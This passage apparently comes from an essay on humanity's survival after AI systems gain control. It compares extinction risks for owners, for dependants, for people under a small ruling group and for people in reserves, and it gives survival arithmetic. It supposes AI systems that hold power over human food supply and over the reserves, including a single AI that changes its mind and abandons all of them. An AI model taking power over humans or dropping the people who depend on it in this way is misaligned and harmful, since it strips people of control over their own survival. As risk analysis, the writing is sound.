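Owners would be the most comfortable, but their losses could be permanent. Suppose a crisis every 50 years cost them half their share of the world's wealth, and they could never regain any of it. After 300 years they would have less than 2 per cent of their original share. If the economy grew quickly they might still be rich, though rising land prices could leave them short of food and space.

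Dependants would be in the most immediate danger from a breakdown, because they could starve within weeks. Most people in modern cities already depend on food deliveries, but when those fail, other people want to restore them quickly. Dependants might have to wait for an AI system that had no urgent reason to do so. Keeping some farmland, seeds and basic skills would give them more time.

Rule by a small human group gives some protection against extinction, because the rulers presumably want to live. Everyone else might be less safe. Forethought thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be cruel and narcissistic. If the rulers killed everybody else, a thousand survivors who had children and kept control of their machines could grow back to eight billion in about 800 years, at 2 per cent growth a year. A few immortal rulers who had no children could all die in one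 accident or quarrel.

People could also move between these situations. Owners who lost their property might become dependants, and a supplier who wanted to save money might move dependants to a reserve. Moving in the other direction would be harder, because people could not retake what they had lost and would need somebody to return it. Humanity could therefore outlast any of these arrangements while its position got steadily worse.

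Humanity would be much safer in several reserves than in one. Suppose there were three, each with an independent 0.1 per cent annual chance of failing. If nobody resettled failed reserves, the last would survive for about 1,800 years on average. If people from the surviving reserves could resettle a failed one within a year, extinction would require all three to fail in the same year, and humanity would last about a billion years on average. But an additional one in 10,000 chance each year of losing all three together, for example because a single AI ran them and changed its mind, would reduce the average to about 10,000 years.
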